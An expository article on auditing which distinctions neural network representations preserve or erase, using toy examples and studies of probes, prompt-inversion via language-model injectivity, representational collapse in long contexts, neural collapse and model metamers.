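# How to find out which distinctions a neural network's internal representations merge or discard

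## What does it mean for a representation to lose a distinction?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It works in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear rule to the sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Training sets the weights. Researchers call the lists between input and output the network's activations, or its internal representations of the input.

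Later layers of a network work only from the list of numbers that an earlier layer produces. If photographs of a red light and a green light produce the same list at some layer, the output will be the same for both. People who want to rely on a network therefore have reason to find out which differences between inputs its layers preserve. This is hard because two lists can also be nearly the same, differ in a way that a particular measuring tool cannot detect, or differ in a way that has no effect on the output.

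### Preimages and exact recovery

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) split a network in two at a chosen layer. The representation map, R, takes an input x to its activations R(x) at that layer, and the task map takes those activations to the output. Since R(x) is a list of numbers, it is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and we can measure the distance between the points for two inputs.

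The preimage of a representation is the set of all inputs that R sends to it. Every input belongs to exactly one preimage. *The Next Fourier Transform* (Fanelli, 2026), an essay on how mathematical representations help and hinder, states that a property of the input can be recovered exactly from R(x) if and only if the property is constant on every preimage. If two inputs share a representation but differ in the property, any rule applied to the representation gives both the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. Conversely, if the property is constant on every preimage, it can be recovered by finding the preimage of R(x) and reporting the property's value there.

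That argument holds however much computing power the rule uses. But it rules out only exact recovery, as Fanelli points out, so a rule can still score well on a property that the network has erased. Suppose that nine in ten red objects are square and nine in ten blue ones are round. A representation that holds only colour then allows a guess at shape that is right 90% of the time, although two red objects of different shapes have identical representations.

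Requiring exactly equal representations is a strict standard for a system that computes with fractions, and under certain assumptions, language models provably almost never give two different inputs the same representation. A more practical approach is to widen the preimage to an ε-preimage, the set of all inputs whose representations lie within some small distance ε of the given one.

### Four inputs and four conditions

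Take a world of four objects, each red or blue and each square or circular. Write c = +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s = +1 for square and −1 for circle. Call an object a match if its two signs agree, which makes the red square and the blue circle matches. The product c × s is then +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. (The last column of the table belongs to a layer introduced further down.)

| Object | c | s | c × s | After one more layer |
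|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 | +1 | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | +1 | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | −1 | +1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | +1 | (0, 2) |

Suppose first that R keeps only c. The two preimages are the red pair and the blue pair. Shape varies within each pair, so it is **erased**. The match property is also erased, since each pair contains one match and one mismatch.

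Now suppose R produces (c, 0.001 × s). All four representations still differ, so the map is injective. But red and blue objects lie 2 units apart, while a red square and a red circle lie only 0.002 apart, so shape is **nearly merged**. How much this matters depends on the later processing. A later weight of 1,000 restores shape to full size. But if random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 disturbs each coordinate first, even the best possible classifier identifies shape correctly only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small difference can still be important. Csiszárik and colleagues joined the lower part of one image network to the upper part of another through a narrow linear bottleneck, and found that the magnitude of a direction in the activations did not correspond directly to the information it carried.

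Now suppose R produces (c, s) at full size. Every property of the four objects can then be recovered, including the match. A linear reader computes a weighted sum a·c + b·s + d and outputs "match" when the sum is positive. To classify the two matches correctly, it needs a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, and adding these gives d > 0. To classify the two mismatches correctly, it needs a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0, which give d < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both requirements, so a linear reader can classify at most three of the four objects correctly. For instance, c + s − 1 misclassifies only the blue circle. A reader that multiplies the two coordinates classifies all four correctly. The match property is therefore **retained but not readable** by linear readers, and any claim about whether a property is readable has to specify the kind of reader.

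A reader limited to one coordinate does even worse, because knowing that an object is red leaves the chance of a match at one half, and so does knowing that it is square. In *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, Wu (2026) proves more generally that a computer memory can hold complete information about a target even when nothing a limited reader may look up contains any. Wu also notes that replacing the first of two bits with a bit that records whether the two differ keeps all the information but changes how hard it is to read the original first bit. Likewise, if the representation stores (c × s, s) instead of (c, s), the match becomes a single coordinate, but colour becomes the product of the two coordinates, which a linear reader cannot recover.

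Something very similar happened with Othello-GPT, a small network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe (a small model trained to predict a property from a representation) could tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty only about 75% of the time. A non-linear probe reached 98.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. These reached 99.6%, so the activations did encode the board linearly, but relative to the player about to move. If black or white, mine or yours, and whose turn it is are each coded as +1 or −1, the first is the product of the other two.

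Linear readers often work better on real networks than on the toy network. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that trained models commonly have readout directions for "exactly one of these two features is present", which is the mismatch property. A layer with hundreds of coordinates has room to give the product its own direction.

In language models too, what can be read from the activations depends on the method used. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models fine-tuned (trained further) around hidden concepts. Linear probes identified the concept from the activations with high accuracy, even where translating those activations directly into the model's own vocabulary did not reveal it. However, the probes used activations pooled from twenty fine-tuned models, four for each concept, so they may have learned to recognise traces of the fine-tuning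 rather than the concept itself.

The remaining condition concerns the task map. If R(c, s) is still (c, s) and the output is 1 × c + 0 × s, a linear reader recovers shape perfectly, but changing a square into a circle doesn't change the output. Shape is **readable but not used**. Detecting this requires removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

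Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer fine-tuned to count the objects in simple images. This type of network keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the image. At the final layers, linear probes could predict the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the activations of a patch containing an object. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced those activations with ones from an image with a different count, the network's prediction didn't change. In the middle layers they found the reverse. Probes did poorly on the object patches, but swapping in a patch's activations from a two-object image could change the network's answer for a one-object image from 1 to 2. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a distinction has no effect on the network's output.

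Two further experiments found a gap between what can be read from a network's representations and what the network uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read nesting depth from small networks trained on bracket sequences, but deleting the directions the probes had found had almost no effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a conversation partner's expertise was most readable at layer 8 of a language model, but changing it there had no effect, and interventions began to work only near layer 36. Because the bracket networks had just two layers and the expertise study used one model and 28 base conversations, these results show that the gap exists but not how common it is in large models.

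### Less information, easier to read

By the data-processing inequality, a quantity Z computed from Y alone cannot contain more information about an earlier quantity X than Y does. Layers form a chain of such computations, so no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes losses as happening when different messages converge to the same message, which means that the preimage of that message, the set of messages that map to it, has more than one member.

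The law applies to a layer as a whole. In a transformer, the activations at a single position can gain information from one layer to the next because the network moves it there from other positions.

Later layers can be useful even when they destroy information, because they can make what is left easier to read. Suppose the toy has one more layer, which computes u = max(0, c + s) and v = max(0, −c − s), a weighted sum followed by the common rule that turns negative numbers into zero. The last column of the table shows the results. The red circle and the blue square now share the representation (0, 0), so no reader can tell them apart. If the four objects are equally frequent, the representation has gone from 2 bits of information to 1.5. But u + v − 1 equals +1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch, so a linear reader can now tell matches from mismatches, which no linear reader could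 do one layer earlier.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, observed the same pattern in a large network. They trained linear probes on successive layers of ResNet-50, which classifies photographs. The probes named the wrong category 99% of the time at the input and 31% of the time after the last block of layers, with an almost perfectly steady decline in between. To illustrate, they compare a picture of a lion with hexadecimal code for the same lion. The code contains more information, but a person who needs to spot the lion can use only the picture.

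Shannon's measure of information, on which the inequality rests, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define an alternative relative to a stated class of readers, under which processing can create usable information. They give the example of decrypting a message, where the ciphertext already determined the plain text but few readers could use it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that whether data look random or structured depends on the observer's computing resources.

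However, readability does not always increase all the way to the output. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared all the layers of three language models on a set of tasks and found that on nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. The paper attributes this to middle layers having discarded low-level noise without yet compressing too much.

The inequality also means that a network cannot lose information its input never contained, so a low probe score does not by itself show that the network discarded something. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires inferring how much the true effects vary between them. When the data changed, a probe for a statistic that depends on this variation went from explaining 64% of the statistic's variance to 40%. The most that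 anyone could have extracted from the full input also fell, from 82% to 47%, so the representation still captured about the same share of what was available.

### Which losses matter

The layer that computes u and v merges a red circle with a blue square. If the network's job is to detect matches, this merging is how the layer does that job. Any classifier that gives a thousand photographs of lions the same label has to discard, at some point, what makes each photograph different. Fanelli gives the example of a musical score. Two performances that differ in timing, dynamics and phrasing have the same score, which makes the score useful for comparing and copying what the performances have in common. Someone can use the score to tell which bar a pianist has reached, but not how she is playing it.

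A finding that a network has lost a distinction is incomplete unless it specifies the distinction, the inputs, and the task. A finding that a distinction is unreadable also has to specify the reader, because loss and unreadability have different remedies. Fanelli separates loss from misorganisation, in which the information is present but arranged in unhelpful variables. Loss may call for a richer representation, whereas misorganisation calls for a rearrangement or just a better reader.

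Researchers have several kinds of tools for such an audit. Some search for inputs that produce the same activations as a given input, and so find members of the preimage directly. Probes test whether a specified kind of reader can recover a specified property. Clustering groups activations by closeness, codebooks replace each activation with one or a few entries from a finite list, and sparse autoencoders rewrite it as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. More recent methods have a language model describe an activation in words. Interventions, which alter activations and record what happens to the output, can accompany any of these and provide evidence about whether the network uses a distinction. Hu and colleagues warn that what all such methods find depends partly on how they measure. For example, a codebook with one entry for red and one for blue would assign the square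 and the circle the same code even if their activations were 2 units apart, so the merger would come from the codebook rather than the network.

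## Do neural networks erase distinctions completely?

Some networks do erase distinctions completely, and a single layer can be enough. The toy layer that merged the red circle with the blue square used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the common rule that turns negative sums into zero. ReLUs can also merge whole regions of inputs. For example, a layer with inputs x₁ and x₂ might output max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂). If the output is (3, 0), x₁ must have been 3, but x₂ could have been zero or any negative number.

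*Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) gives a general description of the preimage of such an output. Each positive output fixes the exact value of one weighted sum, which confines the input to a plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions). Each zero shows only that a weighted sum was not positive, which confines the input to one side of a plane. The preimage consists of the points that meet all these conditions, so outputs with many zeros tend to have large preimages. In the two-dimensional networks that Carlsson plots, most of the input region maps to (0, 0). However, a zero from one unit loses no information if another unit preserves what the first discards. Adding a third output, max(0, −x₂), to the layer above would preserve the negative values of x₂.

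Pooling layers erase distinctions by design, because they replace a group of activations with a single summary value. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in the group, and average pooling gives (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2) the same output. For each position in a text, a transformer's attention layers also compute a weighted average of vectors from other positions. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that a transformer with no information about position or order cannot count. It represents the digit sequences 10 and 1100 identically, because an average preserves the proportion of ones but not their number.

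Real transformers receive information about position, and averaging then erases less than one might expect. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, studied networks for DNA whose activations researchers often average over a whole sequence to get one vector. Among 2,000 sampled sequences of 100 letters, no two had the same average. This may be because each position's activations reflect its neighbours. But distinct averages didn't guarantee accurate reconstruction. With one of the networks, the similarity between the original sequence and a trained decoder's reconstruction fell from 0.98 at 10 letters to 0.68 at 100. Kreuer and colleagues point out that finding no collisions in a finite sample doesn't establish that a map is injective.

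A network can also erase a distinction by never receiving it as input. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tried to detect fake user profiles, which people create to promote a product on a recommendation site. Their detectors used the representations of LightGCN, a recommender network. LightGCN's code takes in which items a user rated but not the ratings themselves, so changing a film's rating from one star to five has no effect on the representation. They also prove that if a representation stays the same under some alteration of the profiles, and fake profiles differ from real ones only by that alteration, then no detector that uses the representation can beat chance.

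The practical test came close to this limit. The score was the probability that a detector rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. Against artificially generated profiles, the detectors scored between 0.94 and 1.00. When each fake instead copied a real user's items and ratings and added one to three items to promote, the scores on a film dataset fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. Comparing the raw item lists without any network still scored 0.92 or more. LightGCN does receive the added items, so it nearly merges the copied profiles with the real ones rather than completely erasing the distinction. The scores fell less on two other datasets.

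### Why language models almost never merge two prompts exactly

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under fairly ordinary conditions, different prompts almost never end up with the same activations in a transformer, even though transformers average, normalise and apply non-linear rules at every layer.

The four coloured shapes illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose a layer combines colour c and shape s into a single number, a·c + b·s. This map merges infinitely many points in the plane, but only four points can occur as inputs, and their outputs are a + b, a − b, −a + b and −a − b. Two of these coincide only if a = 0, b = 0, a = b or a = −b. Each condition describes a line in the plane of possible weights, and a line has no area, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of satisfying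 any of them.

A language model also has a finite set of possible prompts, because it has a finite vocabulary of tokens (words and fragments of words) and a maximum prompt length. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that although the parts of a transformer aren't invertible on arbitrary vectors, the model is invertible when its inputs are restricted to token sequences.

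For a real model, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations at the last position as a function of all the model's weights. Under their assumptions, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the lines in the toy example.

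One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that the difference between their representations is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token's vector through to the end. If they differ earlier, an attention layer can copy the first mismatched token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore separate any given pair with probability one. Because there are only finitely many pairs, they also separate all of them at once with probability one.

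The probability that prompts collide remains zero after any finite number of training steps. Each step of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error, is a real-analytic map from old weights to new ones. This map is locally reversible except on a set of weights with no volume. It can therefore stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it onto a set with no volume, such as the set where prompts collide.

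The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the common design for chatbots, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. It assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, that training uses gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, and that the activation functions are real-analytic. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU are real-analytic, but ReLU isn't, because it is zero for all negative inputs and non-zero for positive ones. The proof therefore leaves open whether a transformer with ReLUs merges prompts. People can also deliberately make two prompts collide, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

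Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in more than six existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, computer code and other sources and compared all 5 billion pairs. No two prompts had the same last-position activations at any layer they tested. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest activations, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. No search can cover all prompts, so the general claim depends on the proof.

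### Recovering the prompt from its activations

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from the activations at one layer. In a decoder-only model, the activations at the first position depend only on the first token. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed activations. It keeps that token, moves to the second position, and repeats the search. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials, whereas a search over whole prompts could take V^T. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, the maximum is about a million trials.

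In practice, SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts exactly, including some made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order also succeeded but took more than an hour per prompt. SipIt still works when the activations contain errors, as long as each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position.

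SipIt needs the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the activations at the last position alone determine the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from them to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the general problem as one where injectivity guarantees a single correct answer but computing it is difficult.

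*Rep2Text* (2025) reports how much text a trained decoder could recover from the activations at only the last position, in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. The score for word overlap between the original and the reconstruction fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to about 0.36 for 64-token passages. The decoder recovered the general topic much better than the wording. If the theorem applies to this model, the exact wording was still recoverable in principle, so the missing words could reflect a limit of the decoder. However, the model's later layers are also limited in what they can extract, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they recover more than the decoder did.

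### What injectivity leaves open

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe or an inversion method fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This follows from their theorem if "missing" means strictly erased. But the theorem also holds for models with random weights, so even an untrained model that produces gibberish keeps every prompt distinct. We therefore can't infer from injectivity which distinctions a model has learned to make, or which ones it uses.

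The theorem also doesn't set a minimum distance between representations, so training can still nearly merge them. For example, if each training step shrinks b by 10% in the toy layer, which outputs a·c + b·s, then b never reaches zero, and red squares and red circles never get exactly the same output. But after 200 steps, b is less than a billionth of its original size.

Computers store activations with a limited number of digits, so a small enough difference disappears. The proof does not account for this, because it treats weights and activations as real numbers of unlimited precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from a model's activations to its output probabilities and repeats this caveat.

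The effect of rounding depends on whether the weights or the activations are rounded. When Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of several models in 8 or 4 bits, they found no collisions, and the smallest distances between final activations grew. But rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, whose activations can still take many values. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding the activations themselves to 8 bits caused no collisions in a large set of prompts, while rounding them to 4 bits caused a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. The paper attributes these collisions to the rounding, which itself merges different activations.

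A difference that survives rounding may still be of no use to the model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) leaves open how the directions the model uses for its predictions relate to the part of the activations from which someone could recover the prompt.

### Exact collisions before the network starts

The injectivity theorem assumes that the input is tokens, and whether it extends to image models is an open problem. Most image systems first resize a picture to a standard size, which removes some distinctions before the network receives it.

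Suppose a program halves the width of an image by averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels. The pairs (10, 20) and (12, 18) both become 15, because their difference, (2, −2), averages to zero. The differences that a linear map sends to zero make up its null space. Real resizing programs use more complicated weighted sums, but shrinking an image still produces fewer numbers, so some non-zero differences must become zero.

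In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) use this principle to construct pairs of images that a vision-language model cannot tell apart. The two images have different correct answers to the same question, such as how many marks they contain, but the difference between them lies in the null space of the resizing step. Common resizing programs store their weights as whole numbers, so it is possible to find differences that resizing removes exactly. The network then receives bit-for-bit identical data for both images, so further reasoning cannot distinguish them.

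Every program of this type has a null space, but the differences in it may be too large to fit into an image, since pixel values run only from 0 to 255. Cakiroglu and colleagues screened 20 resizing configurations and found that 17 allowed the construction. All 17 shrink the image by a whole-number ratio, while the other three use fractional ratios. The three negative results don't rule out other kinds of collision. On three models, the study built 45 pairs of images with identical preprocessed data. It measured the model's decision scores for 18 of these pairs, and the two images in each pair had exactly equal scores. None of 147 control attempts produced a collision.

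The same study gives a formula for how well anyone could tell apart two images whose representations don't collide exactly. Suppose a judge sees the representation of one of two equally likely images and has to say which image it was. The best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two images' probabilities of producing a representation in any given set. This accuracy ranges from 50%, when both images produce the same distribution of representations (TV = 0), to 100%, when the distributions never overlap (TV = 1). For the toy representation that shrank shape to a thousandth of its size and then added noise, TV is about 0.08, which gives the 54% mentioned earlier.

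Without noise, an image always produces the same representation, so the TV between two images is 0 if their representations are identical and 1 if they differ, even in the last decimal place. If they differ, some reader could separate the pair perfectly, although it might have to be extraordinarily sensitive. Passing a similarity threshold therefore doesn't prove that a distinction is absent. Pairs of images with very similar representations are good candidates for a failure of perception, but only exact equality proves that the failure is unavoidable.

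Exact collisions of this kind may be rare in ordinary use. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that natural images are seldom a suitable size, and they did not measure how many everyday errors come from lost detail. When they resized 200 benchmark images to a suitable size, they got 48 colliding pairs, and the added marks were clearly legible in only eight.

### Near mergers in long texts

In a language model, the difference between two inputs' activations can shrink until rounding removes it. Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence of tokens with the same sequence with its last token repeated once. They prove that the activations at the last position become arbitrarily similar as the sequence grows, if the influence of position information fades with distance. They call this representational collapse.

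The effect comes from averaging. Attention divides a total weight of 1 among all positions, so in a long sequence one additional token can get only a small share. Suppose a sequence has n numbers, all 0 except for a final 1, and attention weights every position equally. The layer adds the average to the number at the current position, so the output at the last position is 1 + 1/n. If the final 1 is repeated, the output there is 1 + 2/(n + 1). Many language models run in the bfloat16 format, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so both outputs round to 1 when n is large.

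| Length n | Output for the original | Output with the last token repeated | Both after rounding to bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1000 | 1.1818 | 1.1016 and 1.1797 |
| 100 | 1.0100 | 1.0198 | 1.0078 and 1.0234 |
| 1,000 | 1.0010 | 1.0020 | 1.0000 and 1.0000 |

At a length of 1,000, the exact outputs still differ, as injectivity requires, but the stored outputs are the same. Barbero and colleagues show that this small difference remains small at each layer as it passes through a full model.

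They measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. When the prompt asked how many ones were in a string of ones, adding one more 1 to a string of about 50 changed the activations by an amount near the limit of numerical precision. Random digits delayed the collapse, although the distance still tended to fall with length. These results fit the averaging account, since the average of many identical vectors barely depends on how many there are. On a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

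The study also found errors that look like consequences of the collapse. Barbero and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a long string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. When the string reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. It also did much better with a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1. This suggests that the zero was still available in the activations at some position, even when the model answered incorrectly without the hint. The researchers did not measure Gemini's activations, so the errors fit the theory but do not confirm it.

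These results are compatible with the injectivity theorem, because a distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it. But the measurements seem to conflict. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts rose with length and then levelled off, and Gemma 3 behaved similarly. The choice of prompts probably explains the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled prompts from ordinary text and code, which usually differ in many places, while Barbero and colleagues chose pairs that differ by a single repeated token. An audit that samples prompts at random can therefore miss the mergers that matter for a task such as counting.

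A later theoretical paper, *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), extends the collapse beyond repeated last tokens, assuming that the vectors that encode position stay within a bounded range. It also explains why the location of a change matters. If every position attends to the whole text, changing one of n tokens moves the representations of the others by an amount proportional to 1/n. In a decoder-only model, an early token can have a much larger effect, because the first few positions average over only a few tokens.

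*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares representational collapse with rank collapse, in which the vectors at different positions in the same text become alike as the number of layers grows. Rank collapse is a much stronger condition that implies representational collapse, and the paper says it only really occurs in linear systems.

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) describes an even more severe limit. As the context grows, the final activations of a simplified transformer come to depend only on the current token and the overall statistics of the text. The proof assumes one attention head per layer and a text whose statistics don't change from one position to the next. A document that moves from one topic to another doesn't meet the second assumption, so the result provides little evidence about how much of a real document a model loses.

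### Does a classifier keep anything except the label?

Training can push representations together as well. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on their training images. In the last layer before the output, the activations of all training images with the same label moved towards a single point. The researchers called this neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, the layer would keep each training image's label and erase everything else about the image.

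Collapse is usually measured by the ratio of the variance of activations within each class to the variance between class averages, which approaches zero as the classes collapse. But a distinction within a class can remain clear even when this ratio is tiny. Suppose two classes have averages 100 units apart on a line, and each contains two subclasses 0.1 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.01 inside each subclass. The variance within a class is about a millionth of the variance between classes. Yet the subclasses are ten standard deviations apart, so a sufficiently precise classifier can separate them almost without error.

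Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found this kind of structure in real networks. They paired up the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and gave each pair a single label. For instance, aeroplanes and dogs shared one label, and cats and ships another. They then trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on only these five labels until its activations showed neural collapse.

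To test whether the activations still distinguished the original classes, the researchers clustered those within each merged label into two groups, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups and tested it on new images. With each group matched to the class that gave the best score, the classifier was 93% accurate, about as good as the same network trained on all ten labels. The separation was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. The network had nearly merged aeroplanes with dogs but still represented them differently, even though nothing in its training required it to.

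The more similar the merged classes were, the less of the distinction between them survived. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, comes with 20 natural groups such as aquatic mammals. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on those group labels, bicycles blended with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains stayed apart from the bicycles. Classes that were grouped at random separated much better. This should worry an auditor, because the distinctions most at risk were between things that already look alike. The plots cannot show whether the network represented crabs and lobsters identically or just too similarly for this method to separate them.

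The result also depends on the network. Yang and colleagues saw the finer structure in two families of image networks, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. They showed that the original classes can be recovered from a network's representations, but not that the network uses them. The output layer had only five labels, and aeroplanes and dogs shared one, so telling them apart would not have improved the network's answer.

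Full collapse may be uncommon outside the conditions in which researchers first described it. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that it requires long training after the network has reached zero error, although partial forms appear earlier. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports only moderate collapse in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and none on images held back from training. Two-dimensional plots of individual images suggested that the relations between similar classes had disappeared from the activations. Plots of the class averages still showed broader categories in the final round of training, although this structure had gradually weakened. The plotting method therefore caused at least part of the apparent loss in the first set of plots.

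*The Sign Code* (2026) describes small networks trained to recognise house numbers. After 80 passes through the data, the scatter within classes was in most cases still larger than the scatter between them. Yet in networks that were wide and deep enough, the class could be read just from whether each activation was positive or negative. A network can therefore make its labels easy to read without discarding the variation within each class.

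The training method matters too. The model BioCLIP 2 was trained to match photographs of organisms with the text of their scientific classification. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that even after extensive training, differences in appearance within a species survived in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The model can keep this variation because it doesn't interfere with telling species apart. The model also has far more classes than the 768 dimensions of its representation, whereas analyses of neural collapse usually assume fewer classes than dimensions.

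## How can one find inputs that a model treats as the same?

To find out which inputs a layer merges, researchers fix one activation and look for other inputs that produce it, or something very close to it. A property that varies freely among those inputs has little effect on the activation, while a property they all share is probably encoded in it. Researchers cannot list every such input, since even a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. They therefore take samples by building inputs from noise, training a second network to generate them, or searching collections of real photographs.

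### Building an input from noise

In the study of human perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks that classify images and speech. A model metamer is an input that may differ from a natural image or sound but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer.

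One method for making an input that a network treats like a given photograph starts by running the photograph through the network and recording its activations, A, at a chosen layer. It then computes the activations, A′, of a random noise image at the same layer. The mismatch is ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, the distance between the two as a fraction of the length of A. Gradient descent finds the small change to every pixel of the noise image that reduces this mismatch fastest. The method applies that change and repeats the process 24,000 times, leaving the network's weights fixed.

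Suppose a layer with a single output computes x₁ + x₂, and the reference input is (3, 1), so the target is 4. The starting noise is (0.5, −0.5), which gives 0. Both inputs affect the sum equally, so gradient descent raises them at the same rate and stops at (2.5, 1.5). The sum now matches the reference, but the difference x₁ − x₂ is still 1, as in the noise, rather than 2, as in the reference. In this example, gradient descent doesn't change what the layer discards. Real networks aren't linear, but the same effect helps to explain why a metamer for a layer that discards a lot can look like noise.

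A metamer's activations never match the reference's exactly, so the method samples an ε-preimage. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the reference and its activations were much more similar to the reference's than those of randomly paired training examples are to each other. They compared similarity on three measures, using a million random pairs. In these networks, a close match at one layer carries through to all later layers, but earlier layers can still respond quite differently to the two inputs.

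They then tested whether people could recognise the metamers. If a network ignores only what people also ignore when they name an object, a metamer of a dog should still look like a dog. They didn't ask whether a metamer looked identical to its photograph, because people can tell two pictures apart by details that are irrelevant to naming the object.

The image test used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as dogs, clocks and trucks. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 icons, so random guesses would be right about 6% of the time. In the speech test, participants heard a two-second clip and picked which of 793 words was in the middle. Each experiment had about 20 participants.

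Feather and colleagues tested ten image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG-19, two ResNets and several models trained on much larger datasets. Metamers from early layers mostly resembled the originals, and people recognised them. People did worse with metamers from later layers and were close to guessing at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still labelled these images correctly. People's wrong answers at the late layers followed no detectable pattern, so they apparently couldn't tell even roughly what sort of object an image was meant to match. The two speech networks gave similar results.

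Learning from labels doesn't seem to be the cause. Four networks that learned without labels, by giving similar activations to different crops of the same picture, also produced unrecognisable late-layer metamers. Training networks on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, didn't help either.

Adversarial training made metamers considerably easier to recognise. This method adds a small change to each training image, chosen to push the network towards a wrong label, and trains the network to give the right label anyway. Training with random changes of the same size didn't help. Some layers discard part of the activations they receive, which can create false patterns called aliasing. Smoothing the activations first, to prevent aliasing, made metamers from the middle layers much easier to recognise but did little for those from the last layers. For every network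 tested, late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images.

Resistance to adversarial changes does not fully explain why some networks have more recognisable metamers than others. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, but one had much more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was weak and not statistically significant.

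Feather and colleagues also improved recognition without changing the network, by adding a penalty for rough, noisy images to the search. This helped less than adversarial training, and an auditor learns less from it, because the penalty changes which member of the ε-preimage the search finds but doesn't remove the noisy members. Researchers who visualise activations often add such penalties to get natural-looking pictures, which can hide how much information a layer discards.

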